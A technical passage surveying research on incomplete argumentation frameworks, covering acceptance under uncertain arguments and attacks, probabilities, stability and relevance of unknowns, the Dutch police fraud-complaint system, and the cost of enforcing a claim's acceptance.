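Ruling out one completion at a time can take exponentially many rounds. A better version rules out every completion in which the set found in step 2 is sure to remain admissible. In the running example, suppose the program picks the completion with G but without E and F, and finds {C, D, G}. This set would remain admissible if F were added, because G attacks F, but it might not if E were added or G were removed. The next completion must therefore contain E or lack G, which rules out two completions in one step. To find changes that are sure to keep a set admissible, Baumeister and colleagues extended the results of Rienstra and colleagues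 on new attacks between existing arguments.

They tested the method on graphs from a 2017 competition for argumentation solvers. In each graph they picked a random argument to ask about, then made other elements uncertain with a probability of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. For each rate they produced one version with uncertain arguments, one with uncertain attacks and one with both. This gave 4,200 incomplete frameworks for the NP and coNP problems and another 4,200 for the harder ones. The time limit was 900 seconds per question. For comparison, they ran a simple program that passes each completion in turn to an existing solver.

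| Question | Class | Timeouts, one by one | Timeouts, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible credulous, preferred | NP | 2,631 | 121 |
| Necessary, grounded | coNP | 329 | 19 |
| Necessary skeptical, stable | coNP | 2,301 | 192 |
| Necessary credulous, preferred | Π₂ᵖ | 985 | 409 |
| Necessary credulous, stable | Π₂ᵖ | 852 | 559 |
| Possible skeptical, stable (extension required) | Σ₂ᵖ | 3,049 | 603 |
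| Possible skeptical, preferred | Σ₃ᵖ | 3,001 | 822 |

The new method solved about 97% of the possible credulous cases under the preferred semantics, and about 80% of the cases of the harder third-level problem. The gap is smallest for necessary credulous acceptance. Baumeister and colleagues suspect this is because many of the answers were "no", and one completion in which the argument is not accepted is enough to establish a "no".

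On NP and coNP problems, the solver was no slower when the share of unknowns was higher, and it was often faster. Questions about the grounded semantics took about ten seconds on average, whatever the share of unknowns. On the harder problems, run times rose clearly with that share, and the problem on the third level of the polynomial hierarchy took about as long as those on the second.

The answers changed more than the run times did. With no uncertainty, the answer was "yes" in 56% of the solved cases of skeptical acceptance under the stable semantics. When 20% of the elements were uncertain, only 21% of the solved cases were necessarily accepted. Over the same range, the share of "yes" answers for possible credulous acceptance under the preferred semantics rose from 35% to 71%. So in these graphs, most verdicts depended on the unknown elements even when these were a fairly small share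 of the total. The experiment did not go beyond 20% uncertainty, so it does not show how the method would perform for a judge who has seen only a small part of the graph.

### Unknowns that depend on each other

The definition of a completion allows every combination of the uncertain elements, but whether one real argument is present often depends on whether another is. Suppose the second test never took place, so E is absent and only F and G are uncertain. C is then not necessarily accepted, because F could be present without G. But suppose F and G would both come from the same security report, which finds that the program used to send passwords unencrypted and that the current version encrypts them. The judge then hears both arguments if the report exists and neither if it doesn't. C is accepted in both cases, so it is necessarily accepted.

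Merging people's views raises the same problem. If one engineer knows only C, B and D, and another knows all six arguments, the merged framework has eight completions, six of which match neither engineer's view.

Ignoring such connections adds completions that cannot occur and never removes any. So if a claim is necessarily accepted when the judge treats the unknowns as independent, it is still necessarily accepted once the connections are taken into account. The same holds for a claim that is not possibly accepted. The only mistake the judge can make by ignoring the connections is to think that a settled verdict is open.

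Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro proposed a way to state the connections in two papers from 2021, *Reasoning over Argument-Incomplete AAFs in the Presence of Correlations* for arguments and *Reasoning over Attack-incomplete AAFs in the Presence of Correlations* for attacks. They add a list of dependencies to the framework, and a completion counts only if it satisfies all of them. Three kinds are enough:

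- IMPLY(X, Y): if everything in X is present, then so is at least one member of Y.
- OR(X): at least one member of X is present.
- NAND(X): the members of X are not all present.

For the security report, the dependencies are IMPLY({F}, {G}) and IMPLY({G}, {F}).

Together, these three kinds of dependency can specify any set of completions by excluding the unwanted ones one at a time. IMPLY({F}, {E, G}) excludes only the completion with F but neither E nor G, OR({E, F, G}) excludes only the one with none of the three, and NAND({E, F, G}) excludes only the one with all three.

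*Constrained Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2021) takes a similar approach, but uses a logical formula instead of the list. This approach can be used when revising or merging frameworks. The result may be a choice between several graphs, which no ordinary framework can represent (Mailly, 2024, *Constrained incomplete argumentation frameworks*).

Mailly's rich incomplete frameworks add a kind of uncertainty in which two arguments are known to conflict, but it is unknown which attacks which. If a and b conflict in this way, there are three completions: a attacks b, b attacks a, or each attacks the other. Two ordinary uncertain attacks cannot represent this, because they also allow a fourth completion in which neither attacks the other.

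*On Incompleteness in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly, 2022) reports that the extra precision of rich and constrained frameworks does not raise the complexity of the usual questions. This is because the algorithms already guess a completion, and checking that the guess obeys a formula or respects a conflict takes little extra time. *Featured Argumentation Framework* (2025) describes a more general system that includes incomplete, correlated and constrained frameworks as special cases.

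### Where the dependencies come from

Many dependencies follow from how people build arguments, so a judge doesn't have to write them all down by hand. In *structured argumentation*, an argument consists of premises and rules that lead from them to a conclusion. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, use ASPIC+, a well-known system of this kind. They treat the premises or rules as uncertain and examine which completions result.

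Suppose E rests on a test log from the second machine, and someone builds a further argument on E that the fault is in the program because it crashed on two machines. If the only doubt is whether the log exists, either both arguments are in the graph or neither is. A framework with independent unknowns cannot represent this, because it would also have completions with only one of the two arguments.

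Proietti and Yuste-Ginel show that dependencies of the IMPLY kind are enough to describe what uncertain rules do. An argument has to be present whenever the arguments already there use all the uncertain rules that it needs. The same holds for uncertain premises. They then compare five ways of expressing uncertainty about arguments by the sets of completions that each can produce. From least to most expressive, these are:

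1. independent uncertain arguments
2. uncertain premises
3. uncertain rules
4. uncertain arguments with IMPLY dependencies that have a single argument on the right
5. uncertain arguments with all three kinds of dependency

Each step up is strict, meaning that it adds sets of completions the previous step could not produce. Uncertain rules can produce sets that uncertain premises cannot, because in ASPIC+ a premise is also an argument. For example, suppose two uncertain rules lead from an uncertain argument b to further arguments a and c. The completions then contain no arguments, b alone, b and a, b and c, or all three. To produce the same completions with uncertain premises, a would need one that b and c do not use, and this premise would appear in the graph as a fourth argument.

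Uncertain rules and premises affect only which arguments exist, because the attacks between any two existing arguments are fixed. Attacks become uncertain when it is unclear which of two arguments is stronger, since many attacks in ASPIC+ fail if the attacker is weaker than its target. Baumeister and colleagues had suggested representing such unknown preferences as uncertain attacks.

According to *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026), independent uncertain attacks are not enough to represent incomplete preferences between structured arguments. If two arguments have contradictory conclusions and nobody knows which is stronger, the attacks between them have an OR dependency, meaning that at least one succeeds in each completion. There are also IMPLY dependencies, because an argument that defeats another also defeats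 every argument built on the defeated one. Neither kind of dependency is sufficient by itself, but Yuste-Ginel conjectures that the two together are.

Uncertainty about preferences also cannot produce every kind of uncertain attack. For example, it cannot leave open whether an argument attacks itself. An argument cannot be weaker than itself, so a self-attack either always succeeds or never exists.

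### Putting probabilities on the completions

In the running example, C is possibly but not necessarily accepted. This would be true whether C were accepted in one completion out of a thousand or in all but one. A judge who has to decide anyway will want to know how likely C is to be accepted in the complete graph.

In 2011, Li, Oren and Norman introduced probabilistic argumentation frameworks, which give every argument a probability of existing and every attack a probability of existing if both its arguments do. If the elements are independent, the probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. The probability that C is accepted is the sum of the probabilities of the completions in which C is accepted. Anthony Hunter called this the constellations approach and contrasted it with the epistemic approach, in which everyone agrees on the graph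 and the probabilities express how strongly someone believes each argument.

If E, F and G each have a probability of 0.5, all eight completions are equally likely and C has a probability of 3/8. If a second crash is less likely, E might have a probability of 0.2 while F and G stay at 0.5. Each of the three completions in which C is in then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so C has a probability of 0.6. Release is now more likely than not to be the right verdict, even though the graph and the unknowns are the same.

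If every uncertain element has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the elements are independent, an argument is possibly accepted exactly when its probability of acceptance is above 0, and necessarily accepted exactly when that probability is 1. Baumeister and colleagues warn against choosing probabilities just to have some, because they would suggest a precision that the available information may not support.

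The assumption of independence matters more here than before. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks with Marginal Probabilities*, drop it and use only each element's own probability, which gives an interval instead of a single number. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for E, F and G, the interval for C runs from 0.3 to 0.8, whereas assuming independence gave 0.6. It reaches 0.8 if F and G always occur together, because then only E can defeat C. It falls to 0.3 if F occurs exactly when G does not, and E occurs only when F is absent. C then fails half the time because of F and another fifth of the time because of E.

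A judge who uses probabilities also assumes that chance decides which arguments turn up. That is reasonable for a test result. But an opponent of release who knows about E and chooses what to say will raise it, however unlikely the judge thought it was. Only necessary acceptance protects the judge against the worst completion.

### Percentages and rankings

A judge who has no probabilities can still count the completions in which an argument is accepted. In 2024 Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues proposed reporting this count as a percentage of all completions, and studied how the percentage relates to probabilistic frameworks. For C it is 37.5%, which is also C's probability of acceptance if each unknown has a probability of 0.5.

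The two methods do not always agree. In Mailly's example, four of the six completions contain f, because including f adds a choice about its attack. Counting completions equally therefore gives f a probability of 2/3, even if no one has reason to think f is likely to exist. Splitting an unknown into finer possibilities can change the percentage in the same way.

Percentages can also rank the arguments. The four questions already give a rough order, with necessarily accepted arguments at the top and those accepted in no completion at the bottom, but in the running example they put all six arguments in the same class. Counting completions separates some of them, since B, D, E and G are each accepted in four of the eight, C in three, and F in two.

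Such a ranking can mislead when it mixes certain and uncertain arguments. E is in on every completion that contains it, and scores 50% only because half of the completions omit it. All eight completions contain B, but it is out in four of them. The two arguments therefore get the same score, even though E would succeed if anyone raised it and B's success is still open.

### Counting exactly and sampling

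Computing an exact probability is harder than answering any of the possible or necessary questions. The relevant class is #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which covers counting solutions, whereas NP covers only deciding whether one exists. In the translation from formulas to graphs, each completion in which T is in corresponds to one choice of truth values that makes the formula true. If every unknown has a probability of 0.5, multiplying the probability that T is in by the number of completions gives the number of such choices. Any program that computes the probability therefore also solves the counting version of SAT, which is #P-complete.

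Baumeister and colleagues cite results by Fazzinga and others showing that computing the exact probability of acceptance is FP^#P-complete under every nontrivial semantics. FP^#P is the class of functions that a program can compute in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any #P problem in one step. By Toda's theorem, such a program could also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time, including the third-level question about preferred extensions. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro found in 2019 that when the elements are not independent, the complexity also depends on the kind of correlation and on how the framework encodes it.

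Li, Oren and Norman therefore suggested estimating the probability by sampling. The program includes each uncertain element at random with its given probability, then computes the verdict on the resulting completion. It repeats this many times, and the estimate is the fraction of samples in which C was accepted. If the true probability is 0.6, the estimate from 1,000 samples will be within about three percentage points 95% of the time, and the estimate from 10,000 samples will be within about one point.

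The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of unknowns. Each sample is also quick to evaluate under the grounded semantics, because the program only has to label one known graph, but under the preferred semantics it still involves a problem that is NP-complete or harder.

Sampling cannot establish that a claim is necessarily accepted. Suppose a single objection would defeat C and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. About 90% of the time, none of 1,000 samples would include it, and the estimate for C would be 100%.

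## Knowing when to stop asking: stable verdicts and relevant unknowns

When a verdict is still open, the judge can seek more information instead of settling for a probability. In the dispute over the program, the judge can wait for the second test or ask the security team what it has found. Each inquiry takes time, so the judge needs to know which unknowns can still affect the verdict, and to stop asking when none can.

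### When no answer can change the verdict

In 2019, Testerink, Odekerken and Bex defined stability for structured arguments. They wanted to detect when no further information could change the conclusion of an online fraud investigation. Mailly and Rossit then adapted the definition to abstract argumentation. They consider every graph that could result from adding arguments from the argumentation universe to the explored part. The verdict on a claim is stable if the claim is accepted in all of these graphs or in none.

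These graphs are the completions of an incomplete framework whose certain arguments are the explored ones and whose uncertain arguments are all the others in the universe. So a verdict is stable exactly when the claim is necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted, and existing programs can test for both. Only one test is needed, because the explored part is itself a completion. The test is for necessary acceptance if the judge accepts the claim now, and for possible acceptance otherwise.

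After hearing C, B and D, the judge accepts C, but the verdict is not stable because E would reverse it. If the program then crashes on the second machine, the judge will reject C whatever the security review finds, and can stop asking.

*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* refines the definition by treating the labels in, out and undecided separately. Suppose B and D attack each other and E is the only unknown. Under the grounded semantics, C is undecided if E is absent and out if E is present. A judge who only has to decide whether to accept C can stop, because C is not labelled in in either case. A judge who must also say whether the objection to C succeeds still has to find out whether E is present.

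Stability is also useful to someone who wants a particular verdict. Mailly and Rossit give the example of a negotiator whose argument for a preferred offer is not accepted in any future graph. This negotiator can stop defending the offer and switch to one that could still be accepted.

### Which unknowns still matter

If the verdict is not stable, the judge has to find out more, but some of the unknowns may make no difference. *Justification, stability and relevance* identifies the ones that matter using the points where the judge could stop. A partial completion settles some of the unknowns and leaves the rest open. It is stable for a label if the claim has that label in every completion that remains possible. It is a *minimal* stable partial completion if reopening any settled unknown would make it unstable.

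In the running example, there are two minimal stable partial completions in which C is in:

- E and F do not exist, and G is open.
- E does not exist, G exists, and F is open.

Adding an element means finding out that it exists, and removing it means finding out that it does not. Adding an element is relevant if it exists in at least one minimal stable partial completion, and removing it is relevant if at least one of them excludes it. For C to be accepted, the relevant changes are therefore removing E, removing F and adding G. C is out if E exists, or if F exists and G does not, so the relevant changes for that verdict are adding E, adding F and removing G.

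Listing all the minimal stable partial completions can take a long time, but there is a simpler test. Adding an element is relevant for a label if, for some choice of all the other unknowns, the claim lacks the label without the element and has it with the element. For removal, the claim must have the label without the element and lack it with the element. One suitable choice is enough for each unknown:

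| Unknown | Choice of the others | C without it | C with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | F and G absent | in | out |
| F | E and G absent | in | out |
| G | E absent, F present | out | in |

The test works for additions because the implication holds in both directions. If adding U is relevant, then some minimal stable partial completion contains U. Reopening U makes it unstable, so the claim lacks the label in some completion of the result. U must be absent from that completion, and putting it back restores the label. Conversely, if adding U to some completion gives the claim its label, we can start from the completion with U and reopen unknowns for as long as the result stays stable. We can never reopen U, because the claim lacks the label in the completion without U. The process therefore ends in a minimal stable partial completion that contains U.

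Adding and removing the same element can both be relevant. For example, another unknown argument H might attack both B and G. If E exists and F does not, H defends C by defeating B. If E does not exist but F and G do, H defeats G, which lets F defeat C.

The judge can stop exactly when no unknown is relevant. If the verdict is not stable, two completions have different verdicts. We can turn one completion into the other by changing one unknown at a time, and the verdict must change at some step. The unknown changed at that step is relevant.

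The judge has to update the list of relevant unknowns after each answer. Once the judge knows that E exists, F and G no longer matter. A relevant answer may leave the current verdict unchanged. If the judge first learns that G exists, C stays in, but the judge no longer needs to ask about F.

### Which question to ask first

Suppose E, F and G each exist independently with probability 0.5, and each question settles whether one of them exists. If the judge asks about E first, half the time it exists and one question is enough. Otherwise the judge asks about F and, if F exists, also about G. The average number of questions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75.

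If the judge asks about F first and then about E, both questions are always necessary. A third question, about G, is necessary when F exists and E does not, which happens a quarter of the time. The judge therefore asks 2.25 questions on average.

The best order depends on the probabilities. If E has probability p, starting with it takes 1 + 1.5 × (1 − p) questions on average. The judge could instead start with F. If F does not exist, the judge asks about E next. If F exists, the judge asks about G, and then about E if G exists too. This takes 2.25 questions on average, whatever p is, so starting with F is better when p is below 1/6. The best order also depends on how long each question takes to answer. If the second test takes a week and the security report takes ten minutes to read, the judge should probably read the report first.

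Relevance doesn't depend on probability or on the effort needed to resolve an unknown. An unknown that matters in one completion out of a million is just as relevant as one that matters in half of them.

### Changes that the judge cannot do without

For C to be accepted, the judge has to rule out E and either rule out F or confirm G. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, call a change strongly relevant if every way of reaching the desired stable verdict requires it.

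Strong relevance is easy to test with a program for possible acceptance. A change is strongly relevant if assuming its opposite makes the desired verdict impossible. Removing E is strongly relevant because C cannot be accepted if E exists. Removing F is not, because G can still defend C if F exists. The inquiry ends if a strongly relevant change turns out not to hold, which helps explain why E is a good first question when the odds are even.

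Xiong and Zhang developed both kinds of relevance for a different question, whether a given *set* of arguments is an extension. The relevant unknowns can differ from those for a single claim. For example, {C, D} is admissible only if E and F are both absent, because neither C nor D attacks them. G is irrelevant to admissibility because, although it would defend C against F, it is not in the set. G does matter under the complete semantics. If it exists, nothing attacks it, so a complete extension has to include it, and {C, D} is not complete.

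Checking a given set is often easier than checking a claim, because a program that tests whether a claim is credulously accepted has to search for a set that defends it. Under the admissible and stable semantics, only attacks that start or end in the given set can matter. Xiong and Zhang found polynomial-time tests for relevance under the admissible, stable and complete semantics. Strong relevance is in P for these three and for the grounded semantics.

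Relevance remains hard under the preferred semantics even for sets. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because the program has to check that no larger admissible set exists. For the grounded semantics, Xiong and Zhang could show only that relevance for sets is in NP. This case is difficult because a grounded extension has to be built up from unattacked arguments. For example, if a attacks b, and b may or may not attack a, then {a} is a complete extension either way, but it is the grounded extension only if b does not attack a.

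### How hard it is to find out

For a single claim, *Justification, stability and relevance* gives the exact complexity of both problems. The table gives the results for the label "in", and each problem is complete for the class shown.

| How the claim is accepted | Is it stably accepted? | Is a given change relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | coNP | NP |
| Complete, in every extension | coNP | NP |
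| Complete, preferred or stable, in at least one extension | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Stable, in every extension | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Preferred, in every extension | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ |

Stability has the same complexity classes as necessary acceptance. The classes for relevance follow from the simpler test, which searches for a choice of the other unknowns and then checks the claim's label twice. Under the grounded semantics, both checks take polynomial time, so relevance is in NP. For skeptical acceptance under the preferred semantics, each check is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the search raises relevance to the third.

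To show that relevance is this hard, the paper translates questions about stability into questions about relevance. The translation starts with any incomplete framework containing a claim C and adds two certain arguments, Y and Z, and an uncertain argument U. C and U both attack Y, and Y attacks Z. If C is in, then Y is out and Z is in, with or without U. If C is not in, then Z is in only if U exists. So adding U is relevant for Z exactly when C is not stably accepted, meaning that C is not in under at least one completion.

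Under the grounded semantics, the judge can therefore show that a question is worth asking by pointing to a single choice of the other unknowns for which the answer changes the verdict. In general, there is no comparably short proof that all further questions are pointless.

### Finding the relevant unknowns by computer

Odekerken, in *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2024), presented the first algorithms for listing relevant changes. They use answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes down rules and constraints, and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. For the grounded semantics, the program works as follows:

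1. Choose whether each unknown exists.
2. Pick one unknown to test.
3. Work out the grounded labels with and without it.
4. If the claim has the desired label in only one of the two cases, record the change that produces it.

The solver can combine the results for all possible choices, so one run produces the whole list. Before that run, the program can delete every argument with no path of attacks to the claim, since such arguments cannot affect the claim's label.

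Odekerken tested the program on 500 random graphs with 50 to 250 arguments, 100 graphs of each size. Each graph had one and a half times as many attacks as arguments, and between 10% and 40% of the elements were uncertain. The program had 60 seconds for each graph.

| Arguments | Finished without deletion | Finished with deletion | Average time with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 0.16 s |
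| 100 | 96 | 98 | 0.69 s |
| 150 | 88 | 96 | 2.13 s |
| 200 | 79 | 84 | 1.51 s |
| 250 | 80 | 86 | 1.93 s |

The averages include only the graphs that the program finished, so they understate how long the larger ones take.

Credulous acceptance under the complete semantics needs repeated calls to the solver. The algorithm finds a completion in which some extension contains the claim, then changes each unknown in turn to see whether some extension still contains it. It then excludes that completion and looks for another. This works only for much smaller graphs. It finished all the graphs with up to 15 arguments, but only 89 of the 100 with 25.

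### When the unknowns are facts

In practice, people ask about facts, such as whether a buyer has paid, and a single answer can create or rule out several arguments. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, therefore define stability and relevance for arguments built from premises and rules. The unknowns are observations that someone could still make. A conclusion is stable if no consistent set of further observations can change its status.

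One example is a web shop whose address resembles that of a popular shop. By default, the resemblance suggests a deliberate misspelling. A deliberate misspelling suggests deception, as do unrealistically low prices, while a trustmark suggests no deception. At first, an investigator knows only about the resemblance. To make the conclusion "deception" stable, the investigator has to establish that the shop has no trustmark and that either the misspelling is deliberate or the prices are too low. All three observations are relevant, but only the missing trustmark is part of both ways to make the conclusion stable.

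We could translate such a case into an incomplete argumentation framework and test the arguments there. Odekerken and colleagues prove that if an argument is stably accepted in the translated framework, its conclusion is stable too. But a conclusion can also be stable when no argument for it is stably accepted. Suppose a shop claims to be long established and has a page on a review site but few reviews, and the investigator does not know whether it registered recently. If it did, that explains the lack of reviews, but the shop has lied about its age. If it did not, the lack of reviews is suspicious. The shop is suspect in either case, so the investigator does not need to look up the registration date. The abstract test does not detect this because no single argument for the conclusion is accepted in both cases.

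The translation can also make a useless question look relevant. In another example, a traveler can go by train or by bike, and the arguments for the two are equally strong. Snow would defeat the argument for the bike, but it would also stop the trains, so the weather forecast cannot establish that the traveler should take the train. The forecast seems to matter in the abstract framework because the framework has a completion in which it snows but nobody argues that the trains stop.

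Under the grounded semantics, stability remains coNP-complete in this setting, but relevance rises from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An observation is relevant if, after some set of further observations, the conclusion is not yet stable but adding this observation makes it stable. Checking that the conclusion is stable requires considering every possible set of later observations, which accounts for the extra level in the polynomial hierarchy.

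### The Dutch police's fraud intake system

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year. People used to fill in a fixed web form, and often left out so much that analysts had to contact them again. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes the system that has taken these complaints since September 2019. By the time of writing, people had used it more than 300,000 times.

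The citizen describes what happened in free text. The system extracts facts from the text by matching patterns of words, and the citizen corrects any mistakes. The system then builds the arguments that follow from these facts and checks whether its advice is stable. If not, it lists the questions that are still relevant and asks the one with the highest priority. It repeats this process until the advice is stable. The advice may be to submit a complaint or not, to treat the matter as a civil case, or to have a human expert look at it.

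The system can ask about 15 facts, including whether the buyer paid and whether the package arrived. Its 43 rules are based partly on the article of the Dutch criminal code that defines fraud. Each fact can be true, false or unknown, which would give about 14.3 million combinations, but only about 5.4 million remain because some facts exclude others. For example, someone who ordered no package cannot have received a fake proof of delivery.

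If the citizen says they have waited three months for an order but does not mention payment, the system asks whether they paid. If they have not paid, they cannot be a victim of completed fraud, and questions about the web shop can no longer change that. If they have paid, the system then asks about the shop.

The minimal sets of facts that settle the advice also help explain it. Few of these sets lead to the advice not to submit a complaint, so the developers could write an explanation for each by hand. They had tried machine learning, but its advice was hard to explain, and they lacked good training data because analysts had often been too busy to ask all the relevant questions.

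The system checks stability with a fast approximation because no exact algorithm was available when the developers built it. In a test on 160,000 sets of facts, the check took 1.7 milliseconds on average. Every conclusion the approximation labels stable is stable, but it can miss some stable conclusions. A miss may lead the system to ask an unnecessary question, but never to end the dialogue too early.

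Odekerken and colleagues later compared the approximation with an exact algorithm based on answer-set programming. They tested both on 351 sets of facts drawn at random from the police system's list, rather than on real complaints. The approximation gave the wrong result for 69 of 1,689 conclusions, or about 4%. Both methods took about a tenth of a second per set, so speed is no longer a reason to accept these errors in a system of this size.

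Testing whether a single fact was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. The difference in complexity between stability and relevance is clear on larger, artificial problems. With a limit of 600 seconds, the exact algorithm checked stability for all 75 problems with 5,000 statements, in about one second each. The relevance algorithm solved all 75 problems with 90 statements, but only 13 of the 75 with 150.

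### When the list of unknowns is incomplete

Like necessary acceptance, a stable verdict protects the judge only against the unknowns on the list. Mailly and Rossit assume that the argumentation universe is finite and known, and the police system covers only the facts its developers put in. The judge will ask some unnecessary questions if the list is too long, and may stop too early if it is too short.

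If people could add any argument at all, almost no verdict would be stable. Someone could overturn an accepted claim by adding an unattacked argument against it, or rescue a rejected claim by adding an unattacked argument against all its attackers. The only exception is a claim that attacks itself, which can never be accepted. The value of a stable verdict therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking the list of possible arguments is complete.

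A cautious judge might add to the list an uncertain argument X that attacks C and stands for "some objection that nobody has thought of". Removing X is then strongly relevant for accepting C. But no question can settle whether X exists, so C never becomes stably accepted. Adding X describes the judge's position accurately, but doesn't help the judge decide when to stop asking questions.

Rough probabilities are more useful here. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a decisive objection that is not on the list, whatever the answers about E, F and G. After ruling out E alone, with F and G still at even odds, the probability that C survives is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68%. After ruling out F as well, it is 90%. The verdict is now stable. No remaining question on the list can raise this figure, but a search for new objections can. It may make sense to start that search earlier if the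 unknowns still on the list are much less likely to matter than the ones missing from it.

Relying on a list is better justified in the police system than in most, because a legal definition limits what can count as fraud. But both the list and the rules have changed. When the rules covered only completed fraud, a buyer who had not paid had no case, whatever their other answers. The police have since extended the rules to attempted fraud, in which the buyer notices the deception in time and does not pay, so not having paid no longer rules out a complaint.

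The system's advice agrees with the analysts' decisions in about 85% of submitted complaints. According to Odekerken, one reason for the disagreements is that analysts decide after the dialogue ends, when they may know more. For example, the police may have since found that the web shop is fraudulent. The 85% therefore depends on the quality of the rules and the information as well as the accuracy of the stability check.

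Judging the web shops themselves is harder to reduce to a list, because no legal rule defines when a shop is fraudulent and fraudsters adapt to the methods used against them. The police use a system that compares each shop with earlier cases, and a human analyst checks all its advice.

The judge in an AI debate has no agreed list of the arguments that the two models could make, and each model chooses which ones to reveal. The judge therefore cannot test whether the verdict is stable, and the debate has to end by some other rule, such as a fixed number of turns.

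## Enforcement: what must be added to get a claim accepted

A judge who cannot list every possible argument can still ask how much it would take to change the verdict. Suppose the judge has heard C, B, D and E, and therefore rejects C, the claim that the program is safe to release. The team that wants to release it wants to know what it must say to get C accepted. In *Expanding Argumentation Frameworks* (2010), Baumann and Brewka posed the general problem of whether changes of a permitted kind to a graph can make a desired set of arguments part of an extension. Finding such a change is called enforcement.

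Enforcement is *non-strict* if the set only has to be part of an extension, and *strict* if it has to be an extension by itself. Suppose the team adds an unattacked argument N, "the bug behind the crashes has since been fixed", which attacks B. The grounded extension becomes {C, E, N}, which enforces {C} non-strictly but not strictly. Non-strict enforcement is enough if the team only cares about C.

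### Which additions can work

*Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* (Baumann, Doutre and colleagues, 2021) sorts additions by the attacks that come with them. The last column of the table covers non-strict enforcement of a claim that does not attack itself.

| Expansion | New elements | Can it rescue a rejected claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | new arguments, and attacks that involve at least one of them | always |
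| Strong | as for normal, but no old argument attacks a new one | always |
| Weak | as for normal, but no new argument attacks an old one | never |
| Local | only attacks between old arguments | always, except sometimes under the grounded semantics |

No expansion can enforce a set with an internal conflict, such as {B, C}. Expansions never remove attacks, so B would still attack C, and every extension must be conflict-free.

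A strong expansion can enforce any conflict-free set by adding a single argument that attacks every old argument outside the set. Nothing attacks the new argument, so it is in and its targets are out. All attackers of the set are among those targets, so the whole set is in. To get C accepted this way, the team would add one argument that attacks B, D and E.

Weak expansions cannot get a rejected claim accepted under the grounded, complete or preferred semantics, because the monotonicity results for these semantics imply that such expansions leave the status of every old argument unchanged. They cannot do so under the stable semantics either. They can under the semi-stable semantics, because a new argument that attacks no old one can still affect which extension leaves the fewest arguments undecided.

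Strict enforcement is harder. If a set does not defend all its members in the old graph, no normal expansion can make it an extension by itself under Dung's four semantics. For example, {C} would have to attack B to defend itself, but a normal expansion adds no attacks between old arguments. A set can also fail because it defends an argument it does not contain. In the graph with only C, B and D, the set {D} defends C, so it is not complete. The new arguments in a weak expansion attack no old ones, so they cannot stop {D} from defending C, and no weak expansion makes {D} a complete extension.

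Local expansions can enforce any conflict-free set under the complete, preferred and stable semantics by adding attacks from its members on every argument outside it. The grounded semantics also requires an unattacked argument to start from. In the graph with C, B, D and E, E is unattacked, and adding an attack from E on B is enough to get C accepted. In the Nixon diamond, where two arguments attack each other, adding attacks leaves both arguments attacked, so the grounded extension stays empty.

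### The smallest number of attacks

Attacking every argument outside the set usually adds far more attacks than necessary. *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?* (Baumann, 2012) studies the smallest change that suffices, measured by the number of attacks added or removed. New arguments don't count towards this number, because an argument without attacks neither creates nor settles any conflict.

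For non-strict enforcement by additions, Baumann gives a formula for the minimum cost. It holds for the complete and preferred semantics:

1. List every conflict-free set of old arguments that contains the ones to enforce.
2. For each of these sets, count its unanswered attackers, meaning the arguments that attack the set without being attacked by it.
3. Take the smallest count. If step 1 finds no sets, the cost is infinite.

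When the judge has heard C, B, D and E, three conflict-free sets contain C. The unanswered attacker is B for {C}, E for {C, D}, and B again for {C, E}. The team therefore needs to add only one attack. It can attack B directly, or attack E so that D defeats B.

Now suppose the judge has also heard F, the objection about unencrypted passwords, but not G. F attacks C, so it cannot join any of the three sets, and none of them answers its attack. The count for each set is 2. One added attack is not enough. Nothing in the graph attacks F, so only a direct attack can defeat it, and that attack does not affect B, which stays accepted as long as E defeats D. The team needs a second attack, on B or on E, although one new argument could make both.

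| Arguments raised so far | Label of C | Cost of getting C accepted |
|---|---|---|
| C | in | 0 |
| C, B | out | 1 |
| C, B, D | in | 0 |
| C, B, D, E | out | 1 |
| C, B, D, E, F | out | 2 |
| C, B, D, E, F, G | out | 1 |

In the last row, {C, G} answers F and leaves only B unanswered. C is still not accepted, but G halves the number of additions needed to change that. An argument can therefore bring one side closer to winning without changing the verdict.

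The formula gives the smallest number of attacks that must be added. This number is sufficient because one new unattacked argument can attack every unanswered attacker of the best set, and the set is then admissible together with the new argument. No expansion can succeed with fewer. In any expansion where C belongs to an admissible set, the members of that set that come from the original graph are conflict-free, but the original graph may leave some of their attackers unanswered. The expansion must add at least one attack on each of these attackers, and each attack has only one target, so it adds at least as many attacks as there are unanswered attackers.

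This reasoning does not use the restriction to strong expansions, so letting old arguments attack new ones, or adding attacks between old ones, does not lower the minimum. The formula also gives the correct minimum for the grounded semantics if the graph has no cycles, because the smallest addition creates none and the four semantics then agree. For the stable semantics, step 2 counts all the arguments outside the set that the set does not attack.

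The smallest change that gets a claim accepted may be an attack on an argument far from it in the graph. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, b and c attack a, d attacks both b and c, and e attacks d. To get argument a accepted, someone could add two attacks, one on b and one on c. A single attack on e also works, because it restores d, which defeats both b and c.

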